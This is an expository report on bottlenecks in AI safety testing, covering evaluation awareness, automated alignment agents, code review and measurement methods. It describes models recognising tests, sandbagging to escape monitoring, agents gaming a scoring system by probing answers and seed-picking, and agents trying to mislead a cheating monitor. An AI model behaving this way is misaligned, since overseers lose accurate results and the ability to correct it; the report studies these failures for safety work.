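Unpublished flaws would stay useful for longer, but they are expensive. At a quoted price of $50,000 to $100,000 each, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. A frontier developer could pay that, unlike many outside testers. The owner would also have to leave the flaws unrepaired while the test was in use, putting everyone who uses the software at risk.

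### Expert judgement in place of tests

When tests stop being informative, developers ask people for their judgment. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of Anthropic's thresholds on AI research tasks, and on one set it scored 0.61, just above the 0.60 threshold for closer study. Anthropic relied instead on its survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether three months of improvements to the model's tools would give it more than a 50% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher.

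The reported result was that none of the 16 thought so. At first, though, eleven said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the five who gave the latter two answers had also given other answers that seemed inconsistent with them, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

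Anthropic describes contacting only the people who had given the more alarming answers, which could only lower the number who expected replacement. Clarifying confusing answers is sensible, but asking all 16 people to explain theirs would have been fairer. Even if the final result of zero out of 16 was correct, the calculation for clean trials shows that it is consistent with up to 17% of comparable staff believing that the model could replace a researcher.

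Staff also said in the survey that the model had trouble managing week-long tasks, judging the organisation's priorities and finding simple solutions. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Such a wide range suggests that the model helped with some jobs much more than others, or that people are bad at estimating their productivity gains.

In biology, Anthropic relies on specialists to grade work people produce with a model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions in a trial of Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who quotes these estimates, thinks Anthropic's judgements are usually right. But he doubts the method would give advance warning of a sudden leap in ability, because each model looks only modestly better than the last.

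Each new judgement also takes time from the same few specialists needed for red-teaming and triage. Employees' opinions of a model aren't very useful until they have used it for a while.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the results may reveal little about how it acts in real use.

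Anthropic tries to detect this by having an investigator review transcripts of automated audits using interpretability tools, which help to show what the model is representing internally. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

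The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the wording behind these figures confusing. It also criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. This criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure cannot tell whether to expect more or fewer failures in real use.

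Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 17,100 are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,700. To restore the original bound, testers would need about 52,600 trials, which would take 17.5 days instead of 10.

Extra trials help only if the scenarios that the model doesn't recognise as tests are typical of real use. A scenario in which a model could do something catastrophic may look especially artificial. If the model recognises all such scenarios as tests, testers could run millions of trials and still learn nothing about how it would act in a real one.

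A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's Risk Report, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, says a model could do this out of reluctance to behave dishonestly, or to improve its chances of being released or escape closer monitoring. The report also warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

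Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluation is looking for and found, to its surprise, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests could still rank the models even though the failure rates they measured were inaccurate. Such tests can help a developer judge whether a new model is safer than the old one, but they are much less useful for showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

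Developers can measure the effect of a model's awareness of being tested by running the same test twice, once normally and once while suppressing the internal signals associated with that awareness. Anthropic suppressed such signals in some audits of Opus 4.6. This comparison at least doubles the number of runs, and suppressing the signals may change other behaviour.

Developers can address this problem directly by making tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and asks different models to continue from the same point. For agent tasks, another model simulates the software tools' responses, using a copy of the original files and a record of earlier tool calls. This uses more computing power than a fixed test, and a capable model may still notice inconsistencies in the simulation. OpenAI says that the next generation of models may easily recognize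 as artificial an environment that seemed real to the previous one, so the company has to keep improving its simulations and checking them against real use.

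## Using AI models to do the evaluation team's work

Developers already use AI models to attack other models, grade their answers and play users in simulated conversations. They have also begun to give models work that only safety staff used to do, such as repairing test software and devising fixes. This greatly speeds up some steps, but people still have to check what the models produce.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

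Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one with harmful aims of its own, could influence the software meant to measure its abilities.

Anthropic thought this risk was small because it believes models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own, and because it found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the evidence may have come from software the model had helped to repair. Tests by outside organisations, which presumably ran on their own software, are better evidence.

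A model can also spoil a test without any bad aims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test runs crash, 40 of them because the model tried to leave its sandbox and the system shut it down. Staff ask the model to stop crashes from distorting the scores, and it writes code that leaves out every crashed run. The change looks sensible, but it lowers the measured rate of escape attempts from 4% to zero. Anthropic warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A company could check for this by asking staff to explain changes they have approved.

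### A3

A3, short for Automated Alignment Agent, is an attempt to automate the fixing step. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe how it turns a single bad answer into a retrained model:

1. A model proposes an explanation of why the request produced the bad answer, then changes the explanation a little at a time to find related requests that also cause the failure.
2. For each variation, it writes 20 harmful requests and 20 similar but harmless ones, so that training can also discourage needless refusals. Ten rounds of this produced more than 1,000 requests of each kind.
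3. It keeps some of the most unusual variations out of training, for a final test.
4. A second agent fine-tunes the target model 30 times, adjusting the settings and the mixture of data after each attempt. It aims for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than one percentage point on tests of general ability, with as few false alarms as possible.

The researchers tried A3 on three failures in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model: political bias, jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks, and sycophancy, which here meant giving way to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. The repaired model failed 5.3% of the time on the final sycophancy test. But on a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, its failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The second result probably better shows how widely the repair works, because A3 had generated the first test.

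A3 was much less effective on a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training Llama with the settings that suited Qwen cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this damage by filling 85% of the training data with ordinary examples, but that left few corrective ones, and sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend including safety examples in a model's general training instead, which would return a developer to a slower fix. They don't report how long A3 takes, so its effect on a release schedule is unknown.

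### Agents that gamed the scoring

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers as guidance. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers.

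Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000 for 800 hours of combined work. But they also found four ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, when the task was to judge them using the weak model's guidance.
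- Agents repeated the training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers to the test.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting how often agents could submit results helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the scoring. It also says that people will need to inspect the methods as well as the results whenever a company uses such agents.

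The legitimate methods did not always work on other tasks and models. The best one, which the agents had developed on a chat task, scored 0.94 on maths but only 0.47 on coding, and the second best made coding results worse. The team also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and saw a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple set-up explains the weak result, and they tested only one idea. They think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

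### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to repair in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked, and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU.

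The study had stronger defences against cheating than the one in April. Agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor model read their code before it ran. A separate program tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed. The program combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on any one of the benchmarks. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

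The table shows the best result for each failure, the size of the larger model the researchers then tried the method on, and how long the agents took to beat the best human idea. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

| Failure | Gap closed | Size of larger model | Hours to beat best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times | 0 |
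| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2 times | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 times | 7.4 |

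For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the improvement carried over to the larger model. That model was 4.5 times the size of the original for deception, the paper's main example, and 4.7 times for power seeking, the largest ratio, so accounts of the study cite both figures. Even the larger models had no more than about 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents also reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

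The comparison with human researchers covered seven of the failures. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours from their first proposal to beat the best human idea. Five agents worked at once, so this took 32 hours of agent time, or about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour, plus GPU costs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

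The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise their methods after every score, while each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly luck. For reward hacking, every human idea scored zero, so the agents won with their first method that scored above zero. On the four failures where at least one human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, the agents took 8.6 hours to win.

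Anthropic's summary of the study makes the agents' advantage look larger than it was. It says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. They also found that giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

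In a further experiment, closer to a developer's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but the normal procedure must address many more problems than these ten. Sonnet 5 used the same automated auditing tool, Petri, to choose its solution and to measure the final result, so the 65% may be too high.

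Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their method also requires a benchmark for each failure, and nobody has one for a failure that is new or extremely rare. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each attempt to fix one would need many long test runs, so the agents would lose the advantage of trying 150 ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

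### How much faster the whole process becomes

Suppose that searching for a failure takes half of the time between the start of the search and a verified fix, and that models make searching 20 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole process becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/20) ≈ 1.9 times faster.

The table shows a hypothetical 20-day process, with ten days for searching, three for triage, four for fixing and three for retesting. Even an instant search would only double the speed, so the company would also have to speed up the other steps to shorten the process further.

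| Steps made 20 times faster | Total days | Speedup | Share of time spent on triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | 15% |
| Searching | 10.5 | 1.9 | 29% |
| Searching and fixing | 6.7 | 3.0 | 45% |
| Searching, fixing and retesting | 3.85 | 5.2 | 78% |

Triage takes three days in every row, but its share of the total time grows from a small part to most of it. Holding triage at three days is optimistic, because a faster search would also produce more findings to triage, as happened in Project Glasswing.

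Fixing problems faster may not allow more fix-and-retrain cycles either. In the earlier example of a 28-day testing window, each nine-day cycle included two days of diagnosis and four of training. If agents cut the diagnosis to six hours, a cycle would take 7.25 days, and the company would still have time for only three. To fit in a fourth, it would need to save another quarter of a day per cycle.

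The August agents could try so many ideas because each training run took half an hour. At four days per run, 150 attempts in sequence would take 600 days. A developer would have to search with small models or short training runs and hope that the best method also worked in the full process. The repair of the Opus 4.8 checkpoint is encouraging because Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours on a model of commercial size. The attempt to use an April method on Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution.

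### What happened to code review

Researchers have measured what happens when software companies automate one step of a process and leave people to check the results. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

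The company reached the goal after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

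Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and the share they accepted stayed roughly level. But He and colleagues warn that these measures could miss defects, later incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also regard the company's productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry, because it was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use.

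The same thing could happen to a safety team. The number of completed evaluations would rise, and nobody could tell from it that people had stopped reading the transcripts. The danger is greater than in software because a missed safety failure may stay hidden until somebody exploits it, while a bad software update often causes a visible fault and engineers can reverse the change.

Some companies welcome the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review. The paper instead advises companies to decide in advance which code changes may skip human review, and to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly.

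*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra work reached users. It compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use did not.

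Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Part of it may have another cause, since a release can contain any number of commits and developers may simply be publishing larger ones. From the pattern they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model, with equal weights chosen here for illustration,

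output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the work arriving from the earlier stage and h is the human effort at the later one, both relative to their starting levels. The exponent comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If x rises to 20 and h stays at 1, output rises by only 26%, and no further increase in x can raise it noticeably. Increasing human effort by 10% would then raise output by almost 10%. If safety testing resembles software in this respect, a company that has automated its search should spend its next dollar on reviewers.

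### When the checker shares the model's errors

The alternative is to automate the reviewers too. Anthropic has partly done this. A version of Opus 4.5 audited Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4 graded A3's repairs, and Opus 4.8 both carried out the August research and checked it for cheating. But models from the same family learn from similar data by similar methods, so one may miss the mistakes that another makes.

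Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of bad transcripts. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.

The second checker then catches less than half of the misses instead of nine tenths. Using a model from another company should lower the correlation but may not remove it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for instance, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still contradicted the human labels.

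People share blind spots too. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, for example, never asked for a harmful program. People and models probably miss different things, so this is a reason to use both rather than rely on either alone.

Developers can also score models against known answers, so that the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. Some of the August benchmarks worked this way, and the hidden benchmark made it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting the visible ones. But known answers exist only for some failures, and the April agents extracted the answers from the scoring system.

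Shared errors may also matter less when a developer only wants to know which of two models is safer. If a judge misses the same kind of failure in both, it can still rank them correctly. This no longer holds when a developer uses the judge to choose fixes, as A3 does, because the fixes that score best may be the ones that exploit the judge's mistakes.

Anthropic's own reply concerns cheating. The August monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer, sometimes while also cheating in one of the other ways. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor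 caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. It accepts that this may not be true of future models, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The 2.4% covers only the cheating that one Opus 4.8 model found in the work of others. People could estimate how much it missed by reading a random sample of the 1,562 attempts it cleared. If they read 100 and found no cheating, the rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, or about 47 missed cases, which is more than the monitor found. Finding none in 300 would lower that limit to about 16 cases. Reading 300 would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each, and the transcripts were so long that the monitor had to read them in parts.

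## How to measure where the bottleneck lies

When a company automates one step of its testing, the bottleneck often moves to another, so managers have to keep checking where it is. Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, defined a factory's bottleneck as the machine whose speed has the greatest effect on total output. They conceded that this effect can't be measured directly while the line is running. Companies therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence, all of which can be misleading.

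### Timestamps on every finding

The most useful record is a log of when a tester reported each finding, when work on it started and finished at each step, and when its fix passed a retest. The log should also give each finding's severity and the model checkpoint it came from. Staff can use this log to divide the lead time into time spent on work and time spent waiting, and to calculate most of the other measures below.

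Software can record these times accurately for automated tests, but people record them less reliably. If a triage specialist updates all her records on Friday afternoon, the log will show four idle days followed by a burst of work.

Average lead times can also mislead because they leave out unfinished work. If engineers fix nine easy failures in two days each and leave a hard one untouched for 60 days, their average lead time is still two days, because the hard one isn't counted until it is fixed. A company should also report the age of its open failures.

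### Backlogs and utilisation

The longest queue can form in front of a step that isn't the bottleneck. In the invented log below, triage takes one day per finding and the company's only engineer takes four days per fix. The triage team starts on a finding only when the engineer is about to be free, because a new checkpoint could make an early confirmation worthless. For simplicity, every finding is real and every fix works.

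| Finding | Day reported | Days in triage | Days in fixing | Wait for triage | Wait for engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0–1 | 1–5 | 0 days | 0 days |
| B | 2 | 4–5 | 5–9 | 2 days | 0 days |
| C | 4 | 8–9 | 9–13 | 4 days | 0 days |
| D | 6 | 12–13 | 13–17 | 6 days | 0 days |
| E | 8 | 16–17 | 17–21 | 8 days | 0 days |
| F | 10 | 20–21 | 21–25 | 10 days | 0 days |

The engineer is the bottleneck, even though on day 11 three findings are waiting for triage and none is waiting for the engineer. The engineer has been busy since day 1, while the triage team works one day in four. If triage were twice as fast, the company would still complete one fix every four days. With a second engineer, it would complete one every two days, which is as fast as the findings arrive. A manager who saw only the backlog would hire more triage staff instead.

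The triage team's rule sensibly follows Goldratt's advice to slow other steps to the pace of the constraint, but it also moves the queue away from the bottleneck.

Factory engineers avoid this mistake by recording when each step is starved (has nothing to work on) or blocked (cannot pass its work on). *Bottlenecks in Production Lines with Rework* (Biller, Li and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that Kuo's team devised for using these records. If one step is blocked more often than the next is starved, the bottleneck is further down the line. In the log, triage is blocked about three days in four and the engineer is never starved after day 1, so the method correctly identifies fixing as the bottleneck.

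The age of the oldest severe finding at each step is usually more informative than the length of the queue, because backlogs include findings that nobody intends to examine, such as old reports about a checkpoint the company has abandoned.

To calculate utilisation, a company needs the hours available and the hours worked at each step, preferably for each specialism. A step with plenty of spare time is unlikely to be the bottleneck. But an average over a whole testing window can hide a bottleneck that moves between steps. Suppose triage is 100% busy for five weeks and 60% busy for the next five, fixing is the reverse, and retesting is always 90% busy. Retesting has the highest average, yet it is never the bottleneck. The company should identify the bottleneck for each week, then count how many weeks each step was the bottleneck.

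### Rework

The rework rate is the share of a step's work spent redoing failed first attempts. To measure it, staff have to link each failed retest, reopened failure and wrongly dismissed finding to the original record.

In Biller and colleagues' mathematical model of a production line, a change in the share of defective parts could move the bottleneck even when every machine kept the same capacity. Reversing the order of machines in an ordinary line does not change its output, but a simulated line with a rework loop produced about 5% more when its more reliable machines were near the end. The model allowed only a few parts to wait between machines, so this figure does not carry over to safety testing, where backlogs can grow freely. The result is still a reason not to assume that the early steps matter most.

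Rework can also come from a step that has no queue of its own. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) ranks the steps in a chip factory by load, queues, variability, rework and effect on production time. One of the ten worst steps scored 0 out of 1 for both load and queues but 0.90 for variability and 0.82 for rework. Errors from such a step can overload the steps that handle them, even though its own capacity does not limit output.

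If the retest is too easy to pass, the rework rate will be close to zero even though the failures remain in the model.

### Adding capacity to one step

A company can also test a suspected bottleneck by adding people or computing power to that step and counting lasting fixes. This test matches the definition of a bottleneck most closely, but the effect may be too small to see. In the earlier worked example, raising triage capacity from 40 findings a week to 45 raised lasting fixes from 12 a week to 13.5. If the variance of the weekly totals equals their average, as it often does for random counts, the company would need about 89 weeks at each capacity for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

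Adding more triage staff would not make the effect easier to detect, because fixing becomes the bottleneck at 13.5. The company could instead count confirmed failures, which would rise from 12 a week to 18 if triage capacity doubled. Detecting that change would take about seven weeks at each capacity, but it would show only that triage had become faster.

Other changes can also distort the result. A new checkpoint may have more failures than the last one, and new staff take up experienced colleagues' time before becoming useful themselves. A simulation avoids some of these problems by replaying the logged findings with an extra person at one step and calculating when each fix would have been ready. Its result depends on assumptions, such as how quickly the extra person works.

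### Surveys and interviews

Staff time surveys can reveal work that nobody logs, such as answering engineers' questions about an old finding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automated version as one of 14 measures of how AI is changing AI research. Software would classify the activity on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for directing AI tools, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour. The company would track the share of time spent on each.

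Screen-monitoring software could track how much of their week specialists spend reviewing AI output. If that share kept rising, review might be becoming the bottleneck, though a change in the company's priorities could also shift the figures. The hours would not measure how well people reviewed, and the software would miss mental effort and thinking done away from the screen. Staff may also object to being monitored.

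Ordinary questionnaires are easier to run and can cover pressure. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 41% of software developers said they felt pressure to review faster at least about half the time, 34% said they spent extra time understanding poorly explained changes that often, and 28% said reviewing affected their other duties. These answers suggest that reviewers are short of time, but not that reviewing limits the company's output, since people at every step may feel rushed.

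Interviews are the least direct method because they depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to say, but they are the best way to learn why something happens. In the Chinese interview study, a boss hinted that his red-teamers should let the defenders win, which nobody could have learned from timestamps. In the code review study, one developer described an AI-written fix that broke the normal way of viewing mail, which the team realised only after accepting the change. An interviewer should talk to people at every step, since each person mainly sees their own queue and the work that arrives late from others.

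### Defects that reviewers miss

Chan and colleagues also propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" to measure how well people and AI tools check AI-generated work. A company takes random samples of finished work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and records of how staff monitored a training run. For each item, it records any defects, their severity and whether somebody found them during review, after review or only once the work was in use. It also records the kind of human review and how much AI helped. The company then reports the share of items with defects and the time it took to discover them, for each level of severity.

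Time to discovery matters in safety testing because an error in an evaluation can invalidate every result produced before somebody notices it. Recent work looks cleaner than old work because its defects have had less time to surface, so a fair comparison would count only the defects discovered within a fixed period after the work is finished, such as 30 days.

Comparing human with automated review can also mislead when one group reviews riskier changes. Suppose people review the 100 riskiest changes and an AI tool reviews 900 routine ones. If defects later appear in 8% of the first group and 2% of the second, the human reviewers will look four times worse, even though their changes were riskier to begin with. Randomly assigning similar changes to each kind of review would make the comparison fair.

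Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take more effort than their other oversight measures. People may disagree about what counts as a defect in a research result, and much of the work is written partly by humans and partly by AI. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

The table shows how far four of the proposed measures had got by March 2026, according to Chan and colleagues.

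| Measure | What the company records | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Hours that AI saves on each task, including review | Anthropic used an internal survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Time tracking | Share of time spent on each activity | Companies still need the software and a way to protect privacy |
| Retrospectives | Defects, severity, time to discovery and type of review | Companies still need a system for labelling and tracking the work |
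| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts by a model that the company's checks catch | Researchers have run similar tests, but these may not reflect companies' real systems |

Even the survey covered only part of the proposal, because Anthropic asked whether the model could replace a junior researcher but not how long people spent checking its work. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their measures show a problem only after it has developed, and that outsiders would struggle to verify figures a company collected about itself.

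### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a company could collect all of Chan's measures and the figures that AI companies publish and still not know when to slow down. Anthropic reported, for example, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Led" here means that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result, but the person does not have to understand it. OpenAI and Anthropic also report how often people intervene in agents' work, but neither has named a value at which it would limit automation.

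Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects on GitHub. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026, using data from 224 organisations with 54,000 to 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. To treat old and new changes alike, they counted only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of submission.

The share of pull requests that another person reviewed stayed at about 80% where the researchers detected no use of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower where they did detect AI, but this gap disappeared when they gave each contributor equal weight. Human comments per 1,000 lines of code fell much more, and by June 2026 were at 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. For accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter, often with automated tools, the share reviewed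 fell from about 50% to under 30%. It fell only to about 40% in a fixed set of projects, so part of the drop came from changes in which projects were active.

Regular contributors who used AI submitted about three times as much code as before. At 36% of the comments per line, that amounts to roughly the same number of comments, which is what one would expect if reviewers had already reached their limit. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups. The result could also have other explanations, since AI-written code may be longer without being more complicated, and the researchers could detect only some uses of AI. Open-source projects work differently from AI companies, too.

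As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly test whether staff understand their own work. An audit would proceed as follows:

1. The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs.
2. They study it before telling the people responsible, who then get too little notice to catch up on what they don't know.
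3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains the design, the code, the decisions and the results. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to understand each important aspect, but nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does.

After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team had filled the gap. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would not be punished, and teams could appeal.

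The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

Nobody has tried these audits. The proposed pilot would include 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were poor at detecting ignorance.

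The criticism of activity measures is fair, since a manager cannot tell from a falling number of comments alone when to stop. Audits only partly solve this problem. They link a failure to a consequence, but auditors still have to judge which gaps in knowledge are serious, and they would need the expertise of subject specialists, who are already scarce. A failed audit also would not identify the bottleneck, because the team might have lacked time to review the work or might have stopped trying.

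### When speed becomes a target

Any of these measures can become less reliable once managers reward people for improving it. The software company that set out to double its completed pull requests reached its target, but people reviewed a smaller share of those requests. On GitHub, the share reviewed by people stayed steady for ordinary changes, so a manager who tracked only that share would have missed the fall in comments.

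Suppose the invented triage team has to raise its output from 40 findings a week to 50. At the usual rate, 15 of the 50 would be real, but the team reads too quickly and confirms only 12. Throughput rises by a quarter and the backlog grows by 10 a week instead of 20, but the number of lasting fixes stays the same and the team dismisses three real failures a week.

A second specialist could detect wrong dismissals by rechecking a random sample of the 38 dismissed findings without seeing the first decision. Five rechecks a week would have about an 82% chance of catching at least one within four weeks. The company should count these rechecks as part of the team's work, or staff will skip them when they are busy.

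Each measure of speed therefore needs a measure of quality beside it.

| Measure of speed | How people can inflate it | Quality measure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | Submit many versions of one attack | Unique, confirmed failures |
| Findings triaged | Dismiss difficult ones | Share of dismissals that a second reader overturns |
| Fixes completed | Block only the reported prompts | Share that withstand new variations and later checkpoints |
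| Tests completed | Run easy or broken tests | Share of valid results from tests that still distinguish models |
| Average lead time | Fix easy failures first | Age of open failures, by severity |

Every measure in the table can improve when people search less thoroughly, so a company should also check how many failures its red-teamers are missing, for instance with capture–recapture. It can also plant known failures among the findings that reviewers assess, without telling them which are planted, so that they can't give those findings special care. The share they catch directly tests their accuracy.

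### What outsiders can learn

System cards contain test results, descriptions of methods and often the names of outside testers. Readers can sometimes work out how long part of the testing took, as with SecureBio's four days on GPT-6 Astra, but they can rarely tell how many findings were still pending when the company made its decision.

Safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks, contain promises about future testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

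One criterion was how often a company commits to evaluating its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to specify both a fixed interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

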